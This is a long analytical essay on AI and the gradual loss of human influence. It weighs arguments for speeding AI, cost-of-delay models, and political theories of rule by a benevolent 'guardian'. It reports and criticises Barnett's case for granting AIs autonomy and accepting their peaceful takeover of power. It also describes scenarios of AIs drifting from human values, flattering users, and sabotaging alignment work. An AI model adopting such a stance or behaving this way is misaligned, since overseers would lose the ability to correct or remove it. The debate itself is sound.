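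### Whether anyone can control a technology

Barnett and colleagues anticipate the obvious counterexamples to their second step. Governments have held back nuclear power, but they had coal, gas and dams to use instead. They argue that a fairer test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to prevent it. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

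The history of nuclear weapons supports a weaker conclusion than inevitability. Governments failed to prevent the invention, but treaties, alliances and threats have greatly affected who has the weapons and what they do with them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many more could build them, and South Africa built some and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

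Barnett and colleagues concede that we may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, but write that forgoing it entirely seems beyond our ability. Most people who worry about disempowerment could accept that. They can believe that somebody will build AI capable of all human work and still care when it is built, who owns it, and whether the law lets it command soldiers or decide who receives a pension.

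AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, while each bomb needs rare material. However, training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of chips from very few manufacturers, and governments can find the data centres and count the chips. This makes AI easier to control than encryption was, at least until developers learn to train equally capable models with far fewer chips.

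Drago's best positive example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it when it could not compete with coal, and it became cheap enough to compete as production grew. Choices also affected when AI arrived. Drago notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no financial return, and that Google published the design behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. If Drago is right, the two-year gap before GPT-4 resulted partly from a few people's decisions.

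He also accuses Mechanize of circular reasoning, because it counts any technology that people have managed to do without as not decisive. That is partly unfair, since Barnett and colleagues offer a test that one could apply in advance, which is whether the technology gives quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute. But very few technologies in history pass this test, so the rule that people never resist such technologies rests on a handful of cases.

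Kulveit replies that humanity's ability to act together could improve, in which case past failures would be a poor guide. That might be true over centuries, but whether people could improve it before AI takes over most work is much less certain.

### Whether full automation follows

To support the third step, Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean, but somebody still has to be there, whereas a humanoid robot can clean alone, so a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They apply the same reasoning to virtually every job. They argue that AI will help workers while its abilities are limited, but that systems that replace workers will eventually be more competitive, and that any country that refuses to adopt AI will fall far behind.

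Drago thinks tools that help people might keep up with products that replace employees. Such tools have more potential customers, so their makers could learn and improve faster. He suggests AI systems that serve one person and learn from that person's experience, and very capable systems for narrow scientific problems. His case relied partly on AI agents being clumsy in 2025, and AI has since taken on much more of AI development. He admits that the market for these tools would shrink if many people lost their incomes first. Like Mechanize, he has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds this kind of personal AI.

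A more serious problem is that the cleaning example explains only why a firm would buy the robot. Price does not determine who fills the jobs that matter most for political influence. Even if a machine could judge a criminal case better and more cheaply than any person, it would not be a judge until a legislature made it one. A country could automate its factories and laboratories and keep human judges, jurors, legislators and army officers without slowing growth much. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these people might come to approve whatever their AI advisers recommended. They may be right, but that is a claim about how officials behave, and it does not follow from the economics of robots.

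*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), which appeared before the Mechanize essay, distinguishes a weak claim that AI will probably transform society from a strong claim that it certainly will. Fisher and Severini think that anyone making even the weak claim has to argue that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that history will keep following its past pattern, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Anyone making the strong claim has to be certain of all three.

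Both sides have reason to be modest, given the history of such forecasts. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later, the forecaster Theodore Modis, a sceptic of endless exponential growth, fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini report that it is now around 92% in the United States and still rising.

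Their objection undermines claims to know when full automation will arrive, but it does less damage to Barnett and colleagues, who could accept that progress may slow and still expect machines to do all human work one day. Slower progress, however, would give societies decades to adapt, and would greatly weaken the case for resigning ourselves now to that outcome.

### Why inevitability is no reason to hurry

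If full automation is inevitable, trying to prevent it forever is pointless, but it doesn't follow that it should come early. Death is inevitable too, and that isn't a reason to die sooner. Barnett and colleagues need their fourth step to argue for early automation, and they give it far less space than the others. They expect automation to bring material abundance, cures that greatly extend life, less pain and richer experiences, but they do not discuss who would control the automated economy.

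*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who also believes that technology largely determines how societies work, draws the opposite conclusion. Like Duvenaud, the writer doubts that governments will treat people well once governments no longer need their work. Barnett and colleagues list monarchs, nobles and tax officials among the things on which societies converge. If technology determines political arrangements that firmly, there is little reason to assume that elections and welfare states would survive the end of human work.

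The same writer compares how British colonies became independent. Britain was going to lose its empire anyway, but Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and left hundreds of thousands dead. Moving faster towards automation leaves less time to plan, so it raises every risk of the transition. The writer also insists that slowing down harms people, such as those self-driving cars would have saved.

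Barnett himself guessed, in an earlier article that Drago quotes, that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He could still think automation is good, because people could live on investments or government payments. Mechanize has argued that they will, since rich people have failed to stop governments from redistributing large sums today. But today's governments redistribute money in countries where most adults work and vote, so their record is poor evidence of what governments would do in a country where nobody works. Barnett also wrote that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and that AI might then be bad for them.

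Mechanize can't take credit for saving lives by speeding up automation and also deny responsibility for the risks on the ground that somebody else would have done the same. If other companies would automate work just as quickly without Mechanize, the cures arrive on the same date either way and its efforts save no lives. If its efforts do bring automation forward, it shares responsibility for the risks of going faster.

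The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks people who truly believed the outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it, but they could still work to make it happen sooner. The advertisement does give readers a reason to check the evidence for inevitability carefully, since engineers are easier to recruit if they believe they can't affect the outcome.

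Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to be first. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines United States Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often called AI development unavoidable and argued that laws to limit it were neither possible nor desirable. Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that pausing it was unfeasible. Legislators who believe AI development can't be limited don't try to limit it, so nobody learns whether they could have succeeded.

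*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds determinism both in Andreessen's optimism about markets and in the warnings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects doom unless governments cooperate to an unprecedented degree.

### What a year of delay costs

One argument for faster AI does not depend on automation being inevitable. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, justifies acceleration largely by the faster medical progress, greater prosperity and wider choice of products he expects it to bring to the billions of people alive today. If AI would cure diseases, people who could have lived will die during any delay.

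A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a one-year delay costs 30 million lives. Suppose also that AI might kill everyone, about 8.2 billion people. The delay pays for itself in lives if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than

$$\frac{30\ \text{million}}{8{,}200\ \text{million}} \approx 0.0037,$$

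or about 0.37 percentage points. A year that cut the risk from 5% to 4.5% would save 41 million lives on average and cost 30 million. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by about 3.7 points, so nobody who puts the total risk at 2% could justify a ten-year delay this way.

The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.07 points would be enough to justify a year's delay. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters far more than faster progress, because the future could contain so many people. On that view, a tiny reduction in risk would justify a long delay. Barnett's post presents this argument but rejects it, and he says hardly anybody reasons this way about decisions other than AI.

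Delay might also fail to reduce the total risk. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves the world exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, which advanced AI might help to prevent. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk only when the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks.

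### The best time to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the cost-of-delay argument furthest. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Suppose also that superintelligent medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability $p$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

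$$(1-p)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $p$ below about 97%.

That figure compares launching AI now with never launching it. When waiting makes AI safer, waiting is often the best choice. In Bostrom's basic model, if safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is zero when the risk starts at 5%, about eight months when it starts at 20%, and over nine years when it starts at 50%.

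These results overstate the harm of a short delay. Bostrom converts a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Most people alive are young or middle-aged and face their highest risk decades from now. The error matters less for longer delays, because today's population would age, but using realistic death rates would make waiting the better choice in more of the model's scenarios.

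In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He suggests building it quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before using it widely. This advice suits the danger that an AI system will turn on people, but it is poorly suited to gradual disempowerment. By testing a finished system, researchers can learn whether it follows instructions, but not whether governments will still listen to citizens ten years after adopting it.

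In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder had already been surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be worth taking for humanity, and had noted that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even greater risks. *Full speed ahead* reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he would not endorse, all things considered, a view that counts only the interests of people now alive.

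### How attitudes to risk change the answer

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction in each year that it runs. The society can switch it off at any time and keep what it has gained. If $u(c)$ is the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming $c$, it should stop when

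$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{10\%}{1\%} = 10.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra purchase matters less to them.

Even when societies have the same technology and agree on the facts, how long they should run the AI depends on their people's attitude to risk. If doubling consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are (a risk aversion of 1 on economists' usual scale), a society should run the AI for 40 years. It then has only a 67% chance of surviving, but ends up about 55 times richer if it does. If people are more cautious, with a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

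Bostrom notes in his review of earlier models that the cautious society in Jones's model accepts much more risk from AI if AI also lowers death rates. Extra consumption is worth less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, so caution about money gives less reason to refuse a gamble on longer life. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest for medicine and much weaker for cheaper goods.

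### Bringing forward the end as well

The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether faster progress is good over the long run, even when it has no special dangers. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he considers making everything happen earlier and shows that the value of doing so depends on whether humanity also ends earlier.

Suppose that humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as life improves, for a total of 15. If progress jumps ahead by a year and the end date stays the same, the years are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. But if the end also comes a year earlier, the years are worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. Faster progress wouldn't change the date of an asteroid impact, but it would bring forward an end caused by a weapon that people will one day invent. Ord thinks we know too little about which kind of ending to expect, and suggests trying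 to change which things progress fastest.

Barnett could reply that people alive today, whose interests he cares about most, would still gain from earlier cures. AI might also prevent the ending. But Mechanize is trying to speed up only the automation of work, while parliaments, courts and schools change at their usual pace.

### Why the count of lives leaves out lost influence

The break-even sum compares deaths with deaths. If AI left everyone alive, healthy and permanently without a say, the sum would record no loss at all. One can add a term for disempowerment. Let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which a year's delay reduces the risk of everyone dying, $\Delta q$ the amount by which it reduces the risk of permanent disempowerment, and $w$ how bad that would be compared with everyone dying. The delay is then worthwhile when

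$$\Delta p + w\,\Delta q > 0.0037.$$

We can't estimate $w$ from death statistics. If disempowerment is a tenth as bad as extinction, a delay that reduces its probability by 3.7 percentage points is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the risk of extinction. If disempowerment isn't bad at all, as Barnett thinks may be true when it happens peacefully, the extra term is zero.

Influence also affects how many lives faster AI would save. Many children still die because they lack cheap medicine that others already have. If governments or AI's owners choose who gets its cures, saving 30 million lives depends partly on whether ordinary people can still make demands of those governments and owners.

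Delay could itself make people less powerful. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of coups. He also warns that enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerously strong state. Whether slowing AI would protect people's influence therefore depends partly on who enforces the slowdown.

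Speeding up medicine also doesn't require automating everything. AI that designs drugs or reads scans can save lives without replacing tax officials, police or soldiers. Barnett and colleagues would answer that medicine will advance fastest once machines run all the industries that support it. That may be true of laboratories and chip factories, but it isn't a reason to automate an army.

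## Whether a peaceful loss of human influence would be bad

How much a delay is worth depends partly on how bad it would be for people to lose their influence if nobody got hurt. In a hypothetical country, a guardian has taken over the government. Everyone grows richer under its rule and it has been kind so far, but nobody can remove it. The last step of the argument from past progress is that lost influence is no reason to slow AI if people will be better off. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the guardian's rule can accept this, but anyone who thinks its subjects have lost something important will reject it, however rich AI makes everyone.

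### Barnett's case for peaceful disempowerment

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) distinguishes violent from peaceful disempowerment. In the violent kind, AIs take power by force, which he considers wrong. In the peaceful kind, people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, through lawful trade and gradual legal change. He later said in an online discussion that the peaceful kind would probably be good, or at least neutral.

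Barnett's strict definition of "peaceful" rules out AIs that heat the atmosphere until people die, take all human wealth, or subvert law and politics until people have no rights. It therefore covers relative but not absolute disempowerment. This makes his moral claim easier to accept, but leaves open whether a transfer that starts peacefully would stay peaceful. In 2023 he described people handing power to AIs and keeping only their titles, until the AIs' values drifted and the AIs stopped listening to people. He called that outcome very bad. He now says he should have distinguished peaceful from violent disempowerment, but the scenario is still his best guess at how AI could go wrong.

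Barnett's main moral argument is that being made of silicon is no reason to deny a mind its freedom. We let children grow up, gain the legal freedoms of adults and use them to become powerful. If an AI has the mental capacities that entitle a person to those freedoms, Barnett sees no reason to treat it differently. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is how well everyone's preferences are satisfied. On that view, an AI with coherent preferences would count morally even if it did not feel pleasure and pain as we do. He also asks readers to imagine parents who engineer a child to serve them and rewrite its preferences whenever they conflict with that duty. Most people would be horrified, yet he thinks many researchers approach AI alignment similarly.

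In another of Barnett's examples, robots that behave and feel exactly like people come to own most of the world's wealth by lawful means. He challenges anyone who fears a peaceful AI takeover to say how it differs morally from this. One critic answered that people are responsible for the kind of AIs they create, just as they would need to take special care raising babies they knew would one day run the world. This answer works even if AIs matter as much as people do. The comparison with children gives a good reason to treat existing AIs well, but a weaker reason to create AIs that will take over, since nobody wrongs an AI by not building it.

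Barnett would extend AIs' freedoms gradually and restrict AIs that behave dangerously. He had already argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) that such freedoms would also make people safer, because an AI that can pursue its goals openly has less reason to deceive people or escape. This is plausible as long as AIs gain more from cooperation than from conflict. But as people's share of wealth and power fell, they would have less to offer in trade and less ability to inflict losses in a conflict. AIs' incentive to cooperate would therefore weaken as people came to depend on it more.

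### The eighteenth-century aristocracy

Duvenaud treats the decline of the landed aristocracy as a warning to owners. Barnett uses the same example to ask whether such a loss of influence is bad. Industrialisation ended the aristocrats' dominance, but most of the new wealth did not come at their expense, and many of them profited by investing in industry. Most other people eventually became far better off. If the aristocrats had blocked industry to protect their class, they would have done enormous harm.

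The people who gained in this history have interests that plainly count. AI would enrich people too, but much of the influence would go to AIs. If AIs have no interests, their gain benefits nobody and cannot make up for what people lose. Barnett thinks advanced AIs may well be conscious, because consciousness seems widespread among animals and so probably has a useful function that AIs would need too. That is a reasonable guess, but the question is unsettled. Even if some AIs are conscious, competition may favour the most productive ones over those with good lives, as in Bostrom's scenario of a rich economy with nobody whose welfare matters.

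The decline of the aristocracy also made power more equal. A landowner who had once picked the local member of Parliament ended up with the same single vote as his gardener. This history is a good argument for ending a monopoly on power, but a poor one for leaving humanity with only 1% of the influence, because that would replace one dominant group with another. Giving every AI a vote would not solve this, because developers can copy AIs. In a world of 8 billion people and 800 billion AIs, people would have about 1% of the votes, and whoever could copy AIs fastest would win the elections.

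British aristocrats mostly kept their rights and their homes. French revolutionaries executed some nobles and seized many estates, and Russian nobles lost nearly everything after 1917. Politics had more to do with these differences than machines did. British aristocrats could also take up a profession when their rents fell, which people could not do under full automation unless they upgraded their minds or uploaded them to computers, as Barnett suggests.

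A commenter on Barnett's essay noted that the aristocrats lost influence because other people earned wages. AIs might earn no more than the cost of running them, since developers could always make more, and people start out owning all the wealth. Barnett replied that freed slaves also began with almost nothing and gained some autonomy through paid work. He added that AIs could earn more than subsistence until they saturated the labour market, or for longer if regulation limited their numbers. If the commenter is right, AIs may gain little influence peacefully, which would be good news for people who want humans to stay in charge. The comparison with freed slaves is also uncomfortable for Barnett, because legal freedom did not protect their political rights. By the early twentieth century, Southern states had taken the vote from most Black men, largely through poll taxes, literacy tests and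 other laws.

Barnett stresses that aristocrats chose as individuals, and that many chose industry. But someone who hires an AI accountant to save money has not agreed to humanity losing its say. The aristocrats as a group hardly consented either. The House of Lords let the 1832 Reform Act through only after the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the Act's opponents. Few people now think this wronged the Lords, because they had no right to rule everyone else. Lack of consent matters much more when people are entitled to what they lose, and ordinary people may be entitled to a say in their own government.

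The aristocracy never recovered its position, but British voters could still replace a government that turned out badly. If AIs held nearly all the power and began to treat people badly, people would have no way to replace them, like the guardian's subjects.

### Ruin by legal means

In the same online discussion, a critic asked Barnett about AIs that break no laws but buy up farmland for other uses until large numbers of people cannot provide for themselves. Barnett answered that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, whether AIs or humans caused it. But he does not expect this to happen, because automation should create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. He expects people to live on investments, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives and work such as childcare, where customers may prefer a human.

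Investments help only the people who own them, and welfare and charity depend on someone being willing to pay. Abundance makes support cheap, but it doesn't ensure that anyone provides it. Barnett's answer also makes the distinction between violent and peaceful disempowerment less important, since he agrees that a lawful process could have a terrible result.

Something similar happened in Scotland while the British aristocracy was still powerful. From the late eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, landlords evicted tens of thousands of Highland tenants, often because sheep farmers would pay more rent. The evictions were mostly legal, and Britain's economy was growing. In the 1880s the remaining small tenants, called crofters, went on rent strikes and occupied land. Many of them gained the vote in 1884 and helped elect their own members of Parliament the following year, and in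 1886 Parliament gave them security of tenure. Political influence won them this protection within two years, after decades in which growing national wealth had not protected them.

### Handing decisions to well-aligned AI

Barnett is willing to let power pass to AIs with goals of their own. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, instead considers AIs that serve people in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in all these respects. People might get more of what they want by letting it decide, just as a family does better when a ten-year-old doesn't make the big decisions. If so, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

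Davidson's argument depends on the AI being truthful and well aligned, and by "well aligned" he means more than not trying to kill everyone. He suggests giving each person an AI that actively represents their political interests. This would resemble hiring a lawyer. The client follows advice she could not have worked out herself, but she keeps her influence because she can fire the lawyer.

She loses that influence if she can't dismiss him, or can't tell when he has stopped working for her. Davidson imagines that people could get into this position by coming to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and by treating warnings from people with more truthful AIs as attacks on their status. He isn't convinced that this will happen, but the scenario shows why handing over decisions would be safer if people could still take them back.

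AI advisers could also weaken one of the standard arguments for voting. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority of a large group can be right much more often than its individual members. If 10,000 voters each have a 51% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Real voters influence one another, so the actual benefit is smaller. If they all followed the same AI model, the majority would be right exactly as often as the model, and the vote would add no check on the model's mistakes.

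Good advice also can't settle every political question. People who disagree about abortion or the size of pensions may understand the facts equally well but want different things. An aligned AI could find compromises, but when no compromise satisfied everyone, somebody would still have to decide whose wishes prevailed. Whether the guardian could make that decision depends on why people should govern themselves at all.

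### Judging the guardian by its results

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks self-government matters only for its results. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he sets out instrumentalism, the view that a society should have whichever political system would bring about the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives one of his arguments, which is that political power is power over other people, and only protecting those people's interests or rights can justify it. He concludes that because a vote is a small share of that power, nobody is entitled to one regardless of the results.

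Arneson would therefore accept the guardian if its rule could be expected to have better consequences over time than any feasible alternative. But in *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, he agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic.

Someone who cares only about results still has a strong reason to want a guardian that people can remove. Suppose that a government makes 100 important decisions in a generation. Elected politicians get 70 of them right, a good guardian gets 95 right and a bad one gets 20 right. Let $q$ be the chance that the guardian turns out to be bad from the start. If nobody can remove it, its rule beats democracy when

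$$95(1-q) + 20q > 70,$$

which holds for $q$ below one third. Now suppose that people can recognise a bad guardian after ten decisions and return to elections. They would get about 2 of the first ten decisions right and 63 of the other 90, for a total of 65. Trying the guardian then beats democracy for any $q$ below about 83%. The figures are invented, but they show how much more trustworthy a guardian has to be when its subjects cannot correct a mistake.

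The guardian's record of kindness is also weaker evidence of how it will behave in future if it has had reasons to behave well that may not last, such as needing its subjects' work. The main instrumental arguments for democracy concern what rulers do when they have to answer to people. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, and attributed this to politicians' incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Black Americans secured many more public benefits after they regained the vote in 1965.

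In *Power, not Wisdom*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg defends democracy by its results, but doesn't assume that voters are wise. He thinks elections are useful largely because they make it harder for a powerful group to capture the state. If he is right, having a guardian wiser than the voters would not make elections unnecessary. The philosopher Estlund thinks rule by the wise, which he calls "epistocracy", is a serious challenge to democracy even for people who value democracy apart from its results. An AI that governed better would make that challenge far harder to ignore.

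### Whether people need an equal say

Thomas Christiano, another philosopher, thinks people need to be treated well and also to be able to see that they are being treated as equals. People are biased and often mistaken about one another's interests. When they disagree about how to run their society, he argues, only an equal say for each person lets everyone see that they count equally. Even if the guardian weighed everyone's interests perfectly, its subjects would have to take this on trust, so Christiano would find its rule unjust in an important respect.

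The guardian's defenders might reply that a machine could be free of the bias and error that give us reason to distrust human rulers. But ordinary people would have to be able to verify this, and Clark says that nobody can fully explain what goes on inside today's systems. A referendum to appoint the guardian would not help much either. Christiano holds that a society cannot democratically abolish the democratic rights of some of its members, and a permanent appointment would take those rights from people who were too young to vote or not yet born.

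Letting people keep their votes might not be enough if AIs could vote too. Critics of Christiano's view worry about persistent minorities, groups whose members have an equal say but lose every time. Humans could become such a minority if they held only 1% of the votes.

Niko Kolodny's objection to the guardian is that it stands above everyone else. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that much of our political thinking, including our objections to paternalism, comes from a concern that nobody should be anyone's inferior. As Arneson explains Kolodny's earlier work, one person can be another's inferior in power, authority, or the consideration they receive. Such inequality is less objectionable if people can freely leave the relationship, or if it is regulated by a political process in which they have equal influence. The guardian's subjects have neither protection, so its kindness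 does not remove the objection.

Arneson replies that even someone who wants equality might sometimes choose an undemocratic ruler. He imagines a ruler with unrivalled power who uses it to keep everyone else equal. He contrasts this with Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where Catholics could vote but a stable Protestant majority could pass laws that subordinated them. His example shows that equal votes don't guarantee social equality. But the Catholics were subordinated because they had too little influence over the majority, and the ruler's subjects would have no influence over the ruler.

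Kolodny's objection to rule by a guardian may be weaker if the guardian is a machine. Arneson notes that Kolodny's view requires citizens to have equal influence, which could be zero. If a lottery that nobody controlled made every political decision, no citizen would stand above another. A machine with no mind of its own might be more like that lottery than like a king. But Barnett can't use this reply and also count AIs' gains as a moral benefit. Those gains count only if AIs are beings with standing of their own, and then people living under them would have superiors. As a utilitarian, Barnett can reject Kolodny's ideal, but he then has to defend the transfer of power by its results.

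### Freedom under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit considers people unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never uses it. Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. On this view, the guardian dominates its subjects from the first day, because its kindness depends only on its own will.

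Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) applies this to a superintelligence that wishes people well. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," he writes. Even if the AI asked people what they want, they would still need to be able to stop it if its reasons failed to convince them. Citizens of a democracy can ultimately overthrow their government, but Sparrow doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence, or reliably build one that could never turn against them.

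He also describes a harm that people would suffer even if the AI never interfered. Pettit's informal test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People who survive only because a powerful ruler tolerates them have a reason to please the ruler, and they find it harder to plan because they worry about how the ruler will react. An instrumentalist can count this harm too, since anxiety and self-censorship make lives worse.

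Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere at will and nobody could remove God from power. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore think that the right kind of master is acceptable. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy or dominate every other civilisation. A friendly AI could prevent this only if it were able to act against human wishes. Luck concludes that we should want optimal freedom rather than the greatest possible freedom, with a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so.

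Luck's example shows that someone should be able to stop people from committing atrocities. Laws and courts already limit freedom for that reason, and citizens can have some control over them, so the example is not a general case for a ruler that nobody can control. Luck also compares the AI to parents, who have to be able to override their children, but he accepts that adults differ from children in ways that may matter. He is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master. Its subjects could judge its goodness only by its conduct so far, and could not stipulate it as people can when they imagine a perfectly good God.

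Another of Barnett's replies bears on Pettit's view. He says everyone is already extremely weak compared with the rest of humanity, yet most people don't live in fear, because the law protects them. He expects laws to protect people from more powerful AIs in the same way. But millions of strangers would have to agree before they could rob someone, while the guardian would only have to change its mind. The law also protects those strangers from one another, which gives them a reason to uphold it. A large population of independent AIs might have the same reason, though they could still agree to exclude humans from the law's protection. Copies of a single model that could easily coordinate would be more like the guardian.

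### What a critic has to accept

A critic who uses Barnett's reply has to believe that people would stay safe and prosperous after losing their influence. The critic also has to believe either that self-government matters only for its results or that the benefits outweigh its loss. Someone can reasonably hold these views, especially an instrumentalist who expects AI to govern far better than people do. But history gives limited support to the belief that people would stay safe, because the Highland evictions are evidence against it, even though citizens of the Gulf monarchies live comfortably.

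A critic who uses Barnett's reply also has to give up the claim that human influence is safe, because Barnett accepts that people could lose their influence and denies that this would necessarily be bad. Andreessen expects people always to remain the masters of technology, so he could not use this reply without first admitting that they might not.

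## The narrower reply that power would concentrate rather than leave human hands

Unlike Barnett, Davidson doubts that humans as a whole would lose their influence to AIs. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI systems are aligned, humans will probably stay in control, although a few people may end up with nearly all the power. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans in a world that has solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He offers no calculation for this and calls the post rough notes from a couple of days' thinking.

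He starts from the fact that humans would own the machines. Unless AIs earned money themselves, all income would still go to humans, even if nobody had a job.

AIs might earn money if the law allowed it, but Davidson thinks competition from new copies could push their pay down to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. If AIs still earned more than they cost to run, governments could tax that income at over 50% and give the money to people. A commenter objected that companies also face competition, yet some make profits, reinvest them and build lasting advantages. AIs that formed companies could also avoid tax by passing off their own consumption as business spending. Davidson agreed that AIs' pay would probably not fall all the way to their running costs, but thought it might come close.

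He also sees no reason why competition would make AIs the owners. A firm may have to let its AI make decisions that nobody checks, because checking is slow. But the firm can still keep the profits.

### Leaders with honest advisers

Davidson's argument about the state starts from his view that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Humanity as a whole would lose its influence only if these people lost theirs. If alignment is solved, they can have AI advisers that tell them the truth, including that they are about to lose control. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect retaliation. Davidson suggests that, at worst, they could sit in bunkers while their AIs fought for economic and military advantage, then take charge of whatever the AIs had won.

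One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that it is easy to imagine leaders knowingly giving up control. A leader might accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases. Anyone who accepts such a deal can devote everything to winning now, which pressures rivals to accept similar deals. Davidson answered that this scenario involves misaligned AI, since otherwise the leader could hand control to an AI that represented his interests. The co-author responded that aligned AI may perform much worse than the alternative, in which case competitors would not use it even if they knew how to build it.

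Davidson's conclusion therefore requires that someone solve the technical problem of alignment and that the people in charge keep choosing aligned AI, even when less aligned AI would give them an advantage.

### Davidson's case against his own view

Davidson tries to construct the best opposing argument. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for customers. The AIs don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. To keep up, people have to use AIs that give them a little value and divert more than 99% of the resources to ends that are worthless to humans.

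People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that AIs deserve to inherit the future, and others stop caring about anything more than twenty years away. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks.

The leaders might fail to stop this because there are hundreds of them, they distrust one another, and they expect to stay alive and comfortable. Their AIs might be unable to guarantee a treaty. An American AI would have to inspect a Chinese AI's code and training data to confirm that the Chinese AI would keep its word. China would not allow that until somebody had checked that the American AI would not pass on what it learned.

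Davidson doubts that AIs would stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could set millions of them to work on alignment, and AIs honest enough to help would produce better-aligned successors. If the AIs sabotaged the work instead, the danger would be the more familiar one of power-seeking AI.

He then makes the same argument assuming the technical problem is solved. Companies might sell AIs that flatter their customers, and come to believe that these AIs are truthful. People who wanted honest AI could still use it to protect their own wealth, but they might own less than 1% of the total. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still considers it unlikely, because AIs have to be truthful wherever customers can check them, and the companies' own employees have strong reasons to want honest advice.

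He also expects people to live much longer, and thinks beliefs would then change less, because cultures often change when an older generation dies. One reply was that old people usually lose influence long before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the people who shape opinion. On this view, the same would happen to almost everyone under full automation.

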